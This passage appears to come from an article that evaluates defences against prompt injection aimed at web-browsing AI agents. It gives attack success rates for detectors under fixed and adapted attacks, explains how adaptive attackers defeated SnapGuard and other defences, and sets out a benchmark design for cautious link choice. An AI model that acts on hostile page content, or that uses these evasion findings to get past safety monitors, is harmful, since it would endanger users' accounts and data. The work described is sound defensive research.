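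The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could test up to ten versions of a page. Zhang and colleagues then ran the chosen page three more times, so a single lucky attempt couldn't decide the result. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent with the element list completed the harmful action:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack | False alarms on harmless pages |
|---|---|---|---|
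| None | 89.3% | Not tested | None |
| WARD, a trained detector in two sizes | 87.0–88.7% | 92.0–95.4% | 0 of 60 runs for each |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 0 of 60 runs |
| Three simpler detectors | 89.3% | 94.3–95.9% | 0 of 60 runs for each |
| DeAction, a check on each action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 43 of 60 runs |
| Three written warnings | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% | Can't raise alarms |
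| Examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9% | 95.2% | Can't raise alarms |

SnapGuard appeared to detect attacks very well until the attacker adapted. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which was triggered by plain borders in the test pages rather than by the attack itself.

DeAction resisted attacks best, but it raised 43 false alarms in 60 runs. Zhang and colleagues didn't count completed tasks, but an alarm ended the run, so DeAction would have stopped 72% of harmless tasks. If the agent would otherwise have completed all of them, and one task in 1,000 contains a fixed attack, DeAction is worth using only if a successful attack does more harm than losing about 3,800 completed tasks. With the agent that saw only the screen, DeAction raised just 5 false alarms in 60 runs, but adapted attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had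 replaced DeAction's original model with a small one, so the full version might do better. DeAction is also meant to let the agent correct a rejected action, which could save some of the lost tasks.

The written warnings and examples could also make an agent avoid useful buttons. The study doesn't measure this effect, because neither defence can raise an alarm. Counting completed tasks would allow a fair comparison of all eleven defences.

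Zhang and colleagues also trained the larger WARD detector on their own attack pages. It then stopped all of the fixed attacks, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%, or to 38.9% with the screen-only agent. The detector had apparently learned to recognise pop-ups in general more than harmful ones. Training on pairs of pages that differ only in the attack is meant to prevent this mistake.

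The same defences did far better on an older test. When Zhang and colleagues used pop-ups from *VPI-Bench*, which state the malicious request openly, SnapGuard, DeAction and both sizes of WARD each cut the attack success rate from 35.1% to zero. A developer who relied on that result would have greatly overestimated all of them.

All of these rates come from an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that fell for nearly every attack. The pages that fooled it also fooled two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, in most cases without changes. None of the three is a frontier model, so the results are better evidence about the defences than about how often the best current agents would be fooled. The login score also favours the attacker, because typing anything into the fake form counts as a success.

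### How to read a company's attack rate

AI companies often publish attack rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Evtimov and colleagues complained in 2025 that many of the tests behind these figures weren't public, so outsiders couldn't repeat them or compare models fairly.

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, what the attacker learned between them, and which safeguards were running. A company could truthfully have reported GPT-5.5's attack success rate on the same tasks in *BrowseSafe++* as either 0.49% or 65.23%.

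Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models under different conditions, so the figures in their announcements can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's 0.09% for its latest Claude models comes from running each attack ten times without added safeguards and without improving the attack between runs. OpenAI's 95.9% resistance for GPT-5.6 comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which had also supplied the attacks used to train the model. Neither figure shows how the model would fare against a new attacker who could practise on it.

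A more useful report would give the attack success rate after one, eight and 64 attempts and the success rate on benign tasks, both with and without the product's safeguards. It would also separate attacks that changed the agent's answer from attacks that made it take an action. A buyer could put these numbers into the break-even formula.

### A test of cautious navigation

A test of how well an agent chooses links needs to count three mistakes: opening a hostile page, skipping a good one, and asking the user about a safe one. No published test appears to count all three while letting the agent choose its sources freely.

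Such a test could give the agent an ordinary task, like finding a printer driver, twice, with search results that differed in only one link. In one version, the link would lead to the manufacturer's support page, and in the other, to a copy at a look-alike address. The agent would show that it had noticed the danger only if it opened the support page and skipped the copy. If it opened both, it would have missed the warning sign, and if it skipped both, it would just be avoiding that kind of page.

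Some twin test cases should have identical links and differ only in the page behind them, for instance because one page has a hostile comment. The agent can't tell these apart before opening the page, so opening the hostile one isn't a mistake. The test should score what the agent does after reading the page. Penalizing it for opening the page would reward agents for opening nothing.

An agent has to leave most search results unopened, so the test can't treat every skipped page as an error. It needs to record which pages the task required:

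| Link | Agent opens it | Agent skips it | Agent asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, with a visible warning sign | Wrongful opening | Correct | Reasonable, but interrupts the user |
| Safe and needed for the task | Correct | Wrongful skipping | Wrongful asking |
| Safe but not needed | Not an error | Not an error | Wrongful asking |

The lists should also vary in how many safe sources they contain, since that determines how much the agent loses by skipping a page. If a list has no safe sources, the best the agent can do is stop and explain why, and the test should score that as a success. The simulated user who answers the agent's questions should sometimes make mistakes, since real people approve many dangerous requests. A user who always spots the danger would make asking often look much safer than it is.

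The attacker should control everything a real one could: the address, title, extract and page. It should also be free to change its approach after a failure, for instance from a false article to a fake login. *ANGLER* notes that earlier adaptive attacks mostly refined a single narrow method. But the attacker must leave the task possible, as in GPT-Red's exercises.

Software should judge the outcome from the sites' logs and the final state of the user's accounts, because an agent's own report of what it did can be wrong. It also has to check the steps the agent took. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) warns that task success alone can hide an unsafe shortcut. For example, an agent might install the right driver after turning off the computer's virus protection.

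Rare mistakes take many trials to measure. If an agent never opens a page it shouldn't in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake. To save time, researchers could make half of the test lists hostile, as long as they then weight the results by how common hostile pages really are.

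Suppose two agents got the following invented results:

| Mistake | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful openings per 1,000 hostile lists | 100 | 10 |
| Wrongful skips per 1,000 harmless lists | 20 | 50 |
| Wrongful questions per 1,000 harmless lists | 10 | 300 |

Suppose a wrongful skip costs $2, a question costs $0.10, and one list in 1,000 is hostile in real use. Over 1,000 tasks, C's skips and questions cost about $41 and D's cost about $130. For the extra $89, D prevents 0.09 wrongful openings on average, so it is the better agent only if a wrongful opening costs more than about $990. A test that ignored the questions would have put this threshold at about $670, and a developer might have chosen D for tasks where C was better.
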